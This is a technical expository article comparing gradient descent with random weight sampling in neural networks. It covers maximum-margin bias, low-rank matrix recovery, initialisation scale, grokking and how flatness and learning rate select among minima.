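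Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution because the logistic loss flattens exponentially. Once w labels an example correctly by a wide enough margin, the example contributes to each step in proportion to e^(−y w·x). If y(w·x) is 5 for one example and 6 for another, the first has 2.7 times the weight of the second. When w is ten times as long, the values are 50 and 60, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and w becomes a sum of those examples, each multiplied by its label and a positive coefficient. The starting weights become irrelevant because they stay the same size while w grows. A separating vector of this form satisfies the exact conditions for the maximum margin.

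The direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. For almost every dataset, the distance between the two shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the distance, and halving it again would take a trillion steps in total.

### A random separator and a trained one

In one demonstration, Soudry and colleagues use a dataset that includes the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), both with the label 1, and their mirror images through the origin, with the label −1. If we keep only these four points, w separates the classes whenever its direction lies in an arc of about 127 degrees centred on (1, 1). A random direction falls in this arc 35% of the time. With a standard Gaussian prior, guess and check is equally likely to return any direction in the arc, and half of these directions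 have a margin below 0.83. From every starting point, gradient descent approaches the direction at the centre of the arc, which has the maximum margin of 1.41.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that only some of the directions that fit the training data generalise well, and that standard theorems guarantee good generalisation for those with a large margin. Suppose the true rule in the four-point example is given by (1, 1), and new points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error of gradient descent then approaches zero, while the error of guess and check averages 17.6%.

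Multiplying (1.5, 0.5) and its mirror image by ten doesn't change which linear classifiers label them correctly, so the posterior stays the same. But these two points are now far from any reasonable boundary, and the maximum-margin direction turns by 27 degrees, to that of (0.5, 1.5). Gradient descent is therefore sensitive to the lengths of the inputs, which don't affect the posterior. This sensitivity can make gradient descent less accurate. If the true label were the sign of the first coordinate, its error would approach 40%, compared with an average of 26% for guess and check.

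### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The bias toward a large margin depends on the update rule, even on a linear problem. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum or using small batches led to the same maximum-margin boundary, but using Adam did not. They multiplied the second coordinate of every point by 20 and ran Adam for two million epochs. It classified all the points correctly, but with a different boundary.

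The theorem applies exactly to a deep ReLU network only when training adjusts a single layer and drives the loss to zero, and each ReLU eventually stays either on or off for each training example. When training changes all the layers, many settings of the weights can achieve the maximum margin, and Soudry and colleagues expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and saw the pattern the linear theory would predict. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the validation error (the error on images kept out of training) fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident in its mistakes.

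The slow convergence also limits what the theorem implies about comparisons made at the first epoch with zero training error. At that point the direction of the weights may still depend on their initial values, so training could roughly match the posterior at first and diverge from it later. However, Mingard and colleagues' networks matched the posterior more closely after longer training, so the linear theorem is a poor guide to how deep networks change in the few dozen epochs after they reach zero training error.

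### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results about guess and check in a model with several layers. The task is to recover an unknown matrix, W*, from a few measurements. Each measurement is the sum of the entries of W* after each is multiplied by a known number. When there are fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit the measurements.

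The task becomes solvable if W* has low rank. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, so a 5×5 matrix has nine free numbers instead of 25. Then 15 measurements can be enough to identify it.

The model's estimate is a product of d matrices, W = W_d … W_1, optionally with an activation function between them. This is equivalent to a neural network with d layers, because column j of W is the network's output when input j is 1 and all the others are 0. Alexander and colleagues make the width k (the number of units in each hidden layer) large enough for W to be any matrix, so the architecture does not force W to have low rank.

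The training loss is the mean squared error on the given measurements. The generalisation loss is the mean squared error on measurements orthogonal to those. The training data give no information about these orthogonal measurements without an assumption about W*. Since random real numbers never fit exactly, guess and check accepts any draw with a training loss below a fixed threshold.

### Why width defeats guessing

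Suppose W* is a 2×2 matrix whose top row is (2, 1) and whose bottom row is 4 followed by an unknown entry. If W* has rank one, the bottom row is twice the top row, so the unknown entry is 2.

In a two-layer model with no activation function, each of the four entries of W is a sum, over the k hidden units, of the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. For W to have rank one, the product of the two entries on one diagonal must equal the product of the two on the other, which is always true with one hidden unit. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the correlation between these two products is exactly 1/k, which is 0.5 for two units and 0.01 for a hundred. As the width grows, the four entries approach independent Gaussians. In the limit, knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth, so guess and check sets it to a random number centred on zero.

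Alexander and colleagues proved this in general for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh and sine, and for models with no activation function. As the width k goes to infinity, a draw that fits the measurements becomes no more likely to have a low generalisation loss than a draw made without regard to them. For Gaussian weights, the difference between these two probabilities is at most a constant times 1/√k. The theorem does not give the constant, so it doesn't show how wide a model must be for the difference to be small.

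The proof uses the neural network Gaussian process, whose kernel (the covariance between outputs) is zero between any two of the inputs that pick out columns. At each layer, the kernel depends on the average of σ(z_1)σ(z_2) over independent Gaussians z_1 and z_2, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. They don't cancel for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.2 instead of turning them into zero. In a two-layer model with that constant, entries in the same row have a correlation of about 0.2 at every width.

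The theorem relies on a zero kernel, so it does not show that guessing fails in wide image classifiers, where the kernel between similar images is not zero. On the handwritten digits, the infinite-width posterior predicted about as well as trained networks. Matrix sensing is much harder for random sampling because every test measurement is orthogonal to all the training measurements.

### Why gradient descent succeeds at any width

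Alexander and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues to show that gradient descent does better. The theorem covers two-layer models without an activation function and requires the measurements to have a restricted isometry property, which means that the average size of any low-rank matrix's measurements matches the size of the matrix to within a fixed percentage. Two low-rank matrices with the same measurements must then be equal, because their difference also has low rank and its measurements are all zero. Random measurements have this property with high probability if there are enough of them. Under these conditions, gradient descent from very small random weights reaches a low generalisation loss at any width, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows.

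Small starting weights lead to low rank because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the other layer, so tiny weights grow exponentially. Suppose two components of the weights both start at 0.001, and one grows at twice the rate of the other. When the faster one has grown by a factor of 1000, to 1, the slower one has grown by a factor of √1000, to about 0.03. Since W is the product of the two layers, its corresponding components are about 1 and 0.001. If the faster component is enough to fit the measurements, the gradient vanishes and W stays close to rank one.

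Together, the theorems prove that guess and check is worse than gradient descent in one case. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof of its kind.

### Why depth helps guessing

In the same family of models, adding layers has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches space more in some directions than in others, and these differences compound when many matrices are multiplied together. If each layer reduced the second-largest stretch by 30% relative to the largest, it would be 2.8% of the largest after ten layers and 0.08% after twenty. A product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one without any training.

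Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then fails with a probability of order 1/d, where d is the depth. Success means a generalisation loss of at most a constant times the training threshold. Almost all draws are nearly rank one, and the restricted isometry property ensures that a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements is close to W*. The chance of failure falls only as 1/d because the outermost layers may by chance be almost perpendicular to the dominant direction of the layers between them.

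The depth theorem has stricter conditions than the width theorem. The network has no activation function, W* has rank one, the weights are Gaussian, and every draw is rescaled so that the squared entries of W add up to one. The volume hypothesis holds in this setting because the prior suits the target. Peleg and Hein found that guess and check got worse with depth in image classifiers. The results are compatible, because a prior that concentrates on rank-one matrices is ideal for a rank-one target, but that is little evidence about classifying photographs.

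### The experiment with 5×5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5×5 matrices of rank one with 15 random measurements, repeating each comparison eight times. To test the effect of width, they used two layers and drew 100 million random settings of the weights in each trial. As the width increased, the generalisation loss of guess and check rose to that of a single draw that ignored the measurements. Gradient descent did well at every width with tanh and with no activation function, and less well with Leaky ReLU. They couldn't test ordinary ReLU because it sets so many entries to zero that guess and check needed too many draws.

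To test the effect of depth, they fixed the width at five, used between two and ten layers, and drew a billion settings per trial. Guess and check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. The trends held when they replaced the Gaussian weights with uniform ones or measured individual entries instead of weighted sums. Depth also helped guess and check without rescaling each draw.

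With targets of rank two and 22 measurements, guess and check did better in deeper models, as before, but gradient descent did worse. Alexander and colleagues found that gradient descent had reached matrices with a lower effective rank than the target. A preference for low rank can therefore produce solutions whose rank is too low when there are too few measurements to correct it.

The threshold in the width experiment was loose. For a target of this size, a matrix of zeros has an expected training loss of about 0.04, and guess and check accepted anything below 0.02. The depth experiment used a stricter threshold of 0.0035. The width theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a small enough threshold might let guess and check generalise at any given width. They ruled this out only for a two-layer network with square matrices, Gaussian weights and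 no activation function, and a target whose entries are all zero.

### The optimiser and the initialisation change together

A bigger problem is that gradient descent started from a different distribution of weights than the one guess and check sampled from. The theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink in proportion to k^(−27/2), so each tenfold increase in the width k lowers the variance by a factor of about 30 trillion. The theorem for guess and check assumes weights of ordinary size. In the width experiment, gradient descent started from weights a thousand times smaller than usual, while guess and check used the ordinary scale.

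The scale of the weights matters for guess and check even if we ignore rank. With no activation function, each entry of a random product in the width experiment had variance 0.2. A draw that ignores the measurements therefore has an expected generalisation loss of about 0.24, six times that of the zero matrix. A prior with smaller weights would remove much of this loss just by making the random entries smaller.

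A small initial variance might also make guess and check favour low rank. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, the prior density of a weight vector θ is proportional to e^(−|θ|²/(2v)). When v is tiny, hardly any draws fit the data, because the product of tiny matrices is nearly zero. But the density falls so steeply that nearly all the draws that do fit have a length |θ| close to the smallest that can fit. In a two-layer model without an activation function, where W is the product of the two weight matrices, the smallest |θ|² that produces W is twice the nuclear norm of W. This norm adds up how far W stretches space in each of its main directions, and minimising it is a common way to recover low-rank matrices.

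In the 2×2 example, the nuclear norm is 5 if the missing entry is 2 and about 5.39 if it is 0. The density at the smallest-norm weights that give 2 is only about 1.5 times the density at the smallest-norm weights that give 0 when v = 1, but about 10^167 times as high when v = 0.001. This argument is rough because it ignores how many weight settings lie near each solution. But it suggests that at a fixed width, guess and check with small enough weights would also find the low-rank answer, though it would take impractically long.

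Together, the two theorems therefore prove that gradient descent from tiny weights beats random sampling from weights of ordinary size, but not that it beats random sampling from its own starting distribution. The size of the output matters here, unlike in the ReLU classifiers that Peleg and Hein rescaled, so changing the scale of the weights changes the prior as well as the starting point.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also suggests that the harm from width depends on how one scales the prior. It studies a scaling in which the loss, the prior over weights and the spread of the posterior over hidden units remain equally important. A wide network can then imitate a narrow one by replacing each unit with many slightly different copies. The paper uses this idea to analyse guarantees that depend little on width.

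### A guarantee for guessing that weakens with width

The width theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed while the model grows. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied what happens when the amount of data can grow too. They considered ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights are uniformly random within fixed limits, apart from having to fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d computes the target closely enough, then with high probability the risk of the random network is at most of order

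wdWD / n

where n is the number of examples, and the expression leaves out logarithms and constants. The risk here is the probability that a prediction misses the target by more than a set tolerance.

Madhow and Wang extend Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about narrow teachers to deep networks with continuous weights by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. Strongly negative additive constants switch off the unused units, so the weights leading out of those units can take any value. Only the weights leading out of the w active units need precise values, and these are about wW of the W² weights in each layer. The extra factor of d appears because small errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so a deeper target network needs more precise weights.

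For example, if w = 4, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 80,000, while the network has about nine million weights. Random sampling can therefore generalise with far fewer examples than weights. But doubling the width doubles the number of examples the bound requires, so if the width grows while n stays fixed, the bound eventually gives no guarantee. This is compatible with the failure of guess and check in wide matrix models, but it doesn't show that wide ReLU networks fail in the same way, since the true risk may be far below the bound.

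Madhow and Wang also consider training sets in which a constant fraction ε of the labels are wrong. For a suitable depth and number of examples, their upper bound on the risk is then roughly proportional to Wε, where W is the network's width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, Wε is 10 and the bound is useless. They acknowledge that uniform sampling is an unrealistic way to train a network, and use it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. Their theorems do not compare uniform sampling with gradient descent, so they do not show whether gradient descent would keep its advantage as the dataset grows. The binary networks of Pakman and colleagues are still the most direct evidence on that question.

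## How the scale and place of the starting weights change the outcome

In the matrix models, changing the size of the starting weights changed both the prior over functions and the optimiser's starting point, so the two are hard to separate. They can be separated in a network that computes the same function at the start whatever the size of its weights.

### A network that starts at zero at every scale

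Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed what they call a diagonal linear network. It predicts w·x, like an ordinary linear model, but each component of w is built from two trainable weights:

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

Training starts with every u_i and v_i equal to α. This makes every w_i zero, so the network outputs zero for every input, whatever the value of α. Its prior therefore puts all the probability on the zero function and can't explain any difference between a large α and a small one.

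An ordinary linear model started at zero and trained on the single example x = (1, 2) with y = 2 ends at (0.4, 0.8). The table shows where the diagonal network ends on the same example under gradient descent with very short steps, as calculated from Woodworth and colleagues' solution.

| α | w1 | w2 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
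| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

All four solutions fit the example. As α grows, the result approaches (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the w that fit. As α shrinks, it approaches (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and gives the first input zero weight.

This happens because each step changes u_i in proportion to u_i itself, as well as to x_i and the remaining error. Each u_i therefore grows exponentially while v_i shrinks by the same factor, and because x_2 is twice x_1, the growth factor for u_2 is the square of the factor for u_1. When α is 10, the u_i and v_i barely need to change. Moving u_1 to 10.01 and v_1 to 9.99 already gives w1 = 0.4, and moving u_2 and v_2 twice as far gives w2 = 0.8. When α is 0.01, u_2 has to grow about a hundredfold to bring w2 close to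 1. By then u_1 has grown only tenfold, to 0.1, and w1 is 0.01. Similar compounding leads gradient descent to low-rank matrices.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any α, if training fits the data, it ends at the w that minimises

Q_α(w) = α² × sum of q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

among all the w that fit. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α makes Q_α behave like a sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, and when α is tiny the logarithm is nearly the same for every sizeable component, which leaves the sum of absolute values.

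Getting close to the small-α limit can require extremely small starting weights. If the example were x = (1.8, 2) instead, the two components would grow at almost the same rate and w1 would end at roughly α^0.2, so bringing it down to 0.01 would require an α of 10^−10. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why experimenters have had trouble demonstrating the limit in matrix problems. Versions of the network with three or more layers get close to the limit at much larger, more practical starting scales.

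Gradient descent on an ordinary linear model finds the fitting weights closest to its starting point, but on the diagonal network it does so only in the two limits. This affects the comparison with random sampling. If guess and check drew its weights from a very narrow Gaussian around the same starting point, nearly all the draws that fit would lie near the closest fitting weights. At α = 0.1 those weights give w1 = 0.028, whereas gradient descent ends at 0.097. So guess and check would not reproduce gradient descent's result even with a prior centred on the same starting point.

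The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when α is large. If u_1 and v_1 start at 2α and the other two weights at α, a large α leads to (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8), while a small α still leads to (0, 1).

### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, as very wide networks can. The neural tangent kernel then keeps its initial value. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the kernel changes during training, so the network's measure of similarity between inputs adapts to the data.

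For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when

κ = (distance from initial outputs to targets) × (curvature of the outputs) / (slope of the outputs)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope and curvature here describe how the outputs respond to the weights. With a steep slope, a tiny movement is enough to fit the data, and with little curvature, the slope hardly changes along the way. For the diagonal network and the example x = (1, 2), κ works out at 0.2/α². That is 0.002 at α = 10 and 20 at α = 0.1, which matches where the table switches from one solution to the other.

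Whether a wide network trains lazily still depends on the scale of its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues trained two-layer matrix models of width k to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one from 60 of its entries, starting from Gaussian weights with variance α². Gradient descent recovered the missing entries when α²k was well below 1, but left them at their random initial values when α²k was well above 1. To recover the entries, a model of width 100 therefore needs α well below 0.1, and one of width 10,000 needs α well below 0.01. This helps explain why the guarantee for gradient descent on matrices requires smaller starting weights as the model widens.

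Which regime is better depends on the target. If only r of d inputs affect the answer, minimising the sum of absolute values finds the right rule from on the order of r log d examples, while minimising the sum of squares needs on the order of d. Flammarion, Pillaud-Vivien and Pesme, in *Implicit regularisation of gradient algorithms*, give a case with 40 examples and 100 inputs, five of which matter, where the diagonal network's error falls steeply as α shrinks. They also give a target that depends on many inputs, for which the solution with the smallest sum of squares predicts better. A small start helps in the first case because the rule is sparse, much as a simplicity-biased prior helps when the target is simple.

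In image classifiers, the scale of the starting weights has a modest effect. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on all of MNIST, multiplying a standard initialisation by different values of α. Every network fitted the training set completely. The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the last layer. This difference of one percentage point is a large share of the remaining errors but tiny compared with the 90% error from guessing. In their experiments, the standard scale, α = 1, was just outside the lazy regime. Lazy training can raise the error more on harder tasks. Chizat and colleagues found that the convolutional networks people use for images got worse as training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods.

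### Starting from a network that has memorised random labels

Starting weights can differ in place as well as scale. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) constructed a bad starting point. They copied each training image several times, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the correct labels. Constructing this starting point requires the images but not their true labels.

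A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy from both starts, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from a random start and 56.0% from the random-label start. Liu and colleagues then added three standard techniques in every combination: data augmentation, weight decay, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from a random-label start |
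|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any one of the techniques recovers most of the lost test accuracy, and with any two, the starting weights make almost no difference. The pattern was similar across four architectures and four datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 percentage points under plain SGD.

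Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation changes where the search goes, as well as which solution is best at the end. Their distance measurements fit this. From the random-label start, plain SGD moved the ResNet18's weights by about a fifth of the length of the final weight vector, just enough to correct the labels. With all three techniques, the weights moved by 12 times the length of the final vector. This ratio is large partly because the final weights were shorter, since it can only reach 12 if the starting weights were at least 11 times as long as the final ones. The result for momentum is harder to attribute to regularisation, because momentum adds no penalty. At the strength Liu and colleagues used, it speeds up sustained movement about tenfold, and they acknowledge that unusually large learning rates might also have let plain SGD escape a bad start.

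These results rule out the explanation that training resembles posterior sampling because plain SGD moves around weight space until its starting point no longer matters, as Langevin dynamics eventually does. If that were true, both starts would have led to the same test accuracy, but the accuracies still differed after 350 epochs. Plain SGD does not reliably leave a bad region, so its success from ordinary starts depends on the distribution they are drawn from.

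Random initialisation would almost never produce the starting weights in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the results don't show that SGD often ends in bad regions in practice. A network with randomly drawn weights matches 50,000 random labels from ten classes with probability 10^−50,000, averaged over the possible labellings, and matching the labels on the experiment's copied images as well is even less likely. Such starts contribute almost nothing to P_SGD(f|S). Five runs from ordinary random starts differed in test accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The experiment is therefore compatible with a close match between P_SGD(f|S) and the posterior, since both concern weights drawn from the initialisation distribution.

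On CIFAR-10, the bad starts, which were weights that fit random labels, were about as far from the random initialisation as a good solution was. Bad solutions lie close to ordinary starting points, yet SGD doesn't reach them when the labels are correct. They may occupy little volume, or the gradients of correctly labelled examples may point elsewhere. Measuring the distance can't distinguish between these explanations.

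Starting exactly at a bad solution is even worse. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes a network, made in a similar way, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would never change its weights, because the gradient of every batch is zero. Randomly altering the labels during training made the weights move again and brought test accuracy to within one percentage point of that reached by normal training.

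### Why generalisation can come long after the fit

Large starting weights can also delay good predictions without preventing them. The result can be grokking, the late, sharp rise in test accuracy that Fan and colleagues saw on an arithmetic task. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) whose test accuracy eventually reached almost 100%.

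Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that such a network first fits the data lazily, using the features it had at initialisation, and only later learns features that generalise. On their account, generalisation is delayed only if the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task, training starts in the lazy regime, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but small enough that test loss doesn't follow training loss from the start.

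The diagonal network shows how weight decay can cause the second phase. Without weight decay, u_i grows by the same factor by which v_i shrinks, so their product stays at α². Weight decay shrinks both, so the product falls steadily. As long as the network keeps fitting the example, its w at any moment is the one a run without weight decay would have reached from a smaller α. During a single training run, w therefore moves through the values in the earlier table from top to bottom.

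Suppose the true rule is (0, 1), α is 10, the learning rate is 0.0001, and weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 per step. Within about 15 steps, the network reaches (0.4, 0.8), which fits the example. After 230,000 steps, weight decay has brought the network to the equivalent of α = 1, and w1 is still 0.39. After another 230,000 steps, w1 has fallen to about 0.10. Most of the improvement on new inputs comes in the second half of the run, long after the training error has vanished. Halving the weight decay would double the delay, and starting with α = 1 would remove the first 230,000 steps.

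Theorists have proved versions of this for wider classes of model. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) covers several setups with large starting weights and small weight decay, in which an early bias of training leads to an overfitted solution and a different late bias then corrects it. The paper notes that the drift towards a large margin can also provide the late bias, though the transition may be less sudden. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase in which the weights drift along the set of perfect fits towards a smaller norm (the length of the weight vector). According to the position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025), shrinking the starting weights or the network's output removes the delay in various settings.

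### Whether the weight norm controls grokking

*Omnigrok* (2022) proposed a simpler account, that networks generalise when their weight norm lies in a certain range, the "Goldilocks zone". Large starting weights put the network above this range, where it can fit the training data almost at once, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm into this range. Some measurements support this account. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width had similar norms when they grokked, although some took much longer to get there. But *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two training runs whose norms followed almost the same path and found clearly different generalisation.

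Observations like these can't show whether the norm causes grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Their small networks, trained on modular addition, grokked at every value near the usual one, so no particular norm was necessary. But the delay before grokking grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each increase of 10% of the usual value. A run at a high norm that seems never to grok may therefore have been stopped too early.

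This is good evidence that the norm controls how quickly these networks generalise, but it comes from a single preprint. Layer normalisation changed the effect, presumably because it makes the size of many weights irrelevant to the function the network computes, and the delay carried over only partly to a parity task. Truong and colleagues also list earlier reports of grokking without weight decay, in which the norm rose. They trained with full-batch gradients, so batch noise can't have ended the delay in their experiments.

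### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

In the diagonal network, the early solution comes from the starting weights, which leaves open whether random sampling would favour it too. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, with half of the 4,489 pairs of numbers as training data. They used the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

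On the two tasks that the transformer could learn, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised. Ordinary training with the AdamW optimiser nevertheless spent a long time among the much rarer networks that had only memorised. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into their stable arrangement and then changes very slowly. On a third task, which the transformer couldn't learn, the largest volume belonged to networks that also failed to generalise.

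This supports the volume hypothesis for the learnable tasks, but it also shows that an optimiser can end up far from the distribution that volume predicts. Stopping at zero training error, as Mingard and colleagues usually did, would produce memorising networks, while a typical random network with the same loss would have generalised. Volume here is measured by weighting all networks equally within limits that cover the range of weights training normally reaches, so it is not the posterior under the initialisation distribution. The gap between trained and random networks is still hard to dismiss, because it nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, which also removed most of the grokking.

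They found no barrier of low volume between memorising and generalising networks, and so argue that grokking isn't a first-order phase transition like the freezing of water. They attribute the delay in generalising to the tiny gradients that remain once the loss is low. However, their map describes each network by only two numbers, so a path that looks smooth on it could still cross barriers in the space of the network's many thousands of weights.

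To test whether a different search would avoid the delay, they built an optimiser called WanD, which adds random motion and a push away from training losses it has already visited. With WanD, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. But WanD and AdamW both needed about 2,000 steps to generalise, so WanD shortened the delay only by fitting the training data later. Its weight norm rose throughout, to about 175, a counterexample to the idea that a network must reach a small norm to generalise. However, they tested WanD only on arithmetic, and it is sensitive to its settings and unstable near the end of training.

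Even after grokking, trained networks can differ from typical ones. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise additional, noisy data. Networks sampled from the regions of largest volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. The two groups had equal test accuracy before the noisy data was added, but their weights differed, and the sampled networks used a wider range of internal features.

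Grokking may have more than one cause. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that can't memorise its training data. Its training error levels off at the best rank-one fit, while its test error stays well above that. Both errors then drop abruptly as the network moves to a rank-two solution. On this account, noise in the training steps causes the move and so ends the delay.

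## What gradient noise and step size add

Gradient noise can move a network from one solution to another after its training error has levelled off, so it could influence which solution training ends at. Step size matters too, because larger steps amplify the noise. Most theories of how noise and step size affect the solution concern flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises around a minimum.

With many weights, the loss can curve more sharply in some directions than in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the trace.

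The popular view is that SGD tends to find flat minima and that these generalise better. Keskar and colleagues proposed this to explain the advantage of small batches after finding that large batches led to sharper minima, according to *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021).

### A model with two weights

A network with only two weights shows how noise and step size choose among minima. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and the only training example is x = 1 with target 1. The squared loss is

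L = ½(ab − 1)²

which is zero wherever ab = 1. If both weights are positive, these points form a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). The loss is flat along the curve and rises fastest at right angles to it, where the curvature is a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

All these minima compute the same function, which returns its input unchanged. A training procedure that always ended at (1, 1) would have a strong bias over weights but no bias over functions, and it would make the same predictions as one that always ended at (10, 0.1).

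In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected to the flatness theory on the grounds that any ReLU network that generalises well has sharper copies that generalise equally well. These copies exist because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the network's sharpness but none of its outputs.

Wu and Su argue in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that flatness can still be informative. Since the sharpness a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, a fit with a sharpness of 2 can multiply its input by at most 1, while a fit with a sharpness of 100 could multiply it by anything up to 50. A flat minimum must therefore compute a function with a small slope, but a sharp minimum may also do so, which means flatness can be sufficient for good generalisation without being necessary.

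### Steps that are too long for a sharp minimum

Let r = ab − 1 be the error on the training example. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Close to a minimum, this multiplies the error by about

1 − η(a² + b²)

If η times the sharpness is more than 2, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign at every step and grows. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (1, 1) only if η is below 1, and at (2, 0.5) only if η is below about 0.47.

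The same step has an exact effect on the imbalance between the two weights:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

On the curve ab = 1, a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum. When η is small, the error disappears before the imbalance changes much. For example, starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.1, gradient descent ends near (2.04, 0.49), and the imbalance falls by about 1.5%.

A larger learning rate can move the network to a flatter minimum without any noise. Suppose training starts at (2, 0.51), very close to a minimum, with η = 0.6. The error is 0.02 at first, but after nine steps it is −0.79. Errors this large shrink the imbalance quickly, which lowers the sharpness until the error can shrink again. The weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is 2.5.

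Full-batch gradient descent can settle at a minimum of any smooth loss only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. Wu, Ma and E tested this in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018). They trained one network on 1,000 pictures of clothing and another on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using squared loss and full batches. The table gives the average sharpness at the end of training.

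| Learning rate | Clothing | Aeroplanes and cars | Limit, 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.5 | 198.9 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.9 | training diverged | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | training diverged | 0.4 |

Gradient descent almost always ended just below the limit, although flatter minima existed and larger learning rates found them. Wu, Ma and E suggest that sharp minima may be much more numerous than flat ones, so an optimiser tends to find the sharpest minimum it can settle at. If so, flat minima might not have most of the total volume, even if each one has a large volume around it.

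But the path of training could also explain the table. As Geiping and colleagues describe it, Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent makes the loss progressively sharper until training becomes unstable and the loss spikes. Training then recovers, and the loss continues to fall unevenly while the sharpness stays near the stability limit. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. If training approaches the limit from below, it will end near it whether or not sharp minima are common.

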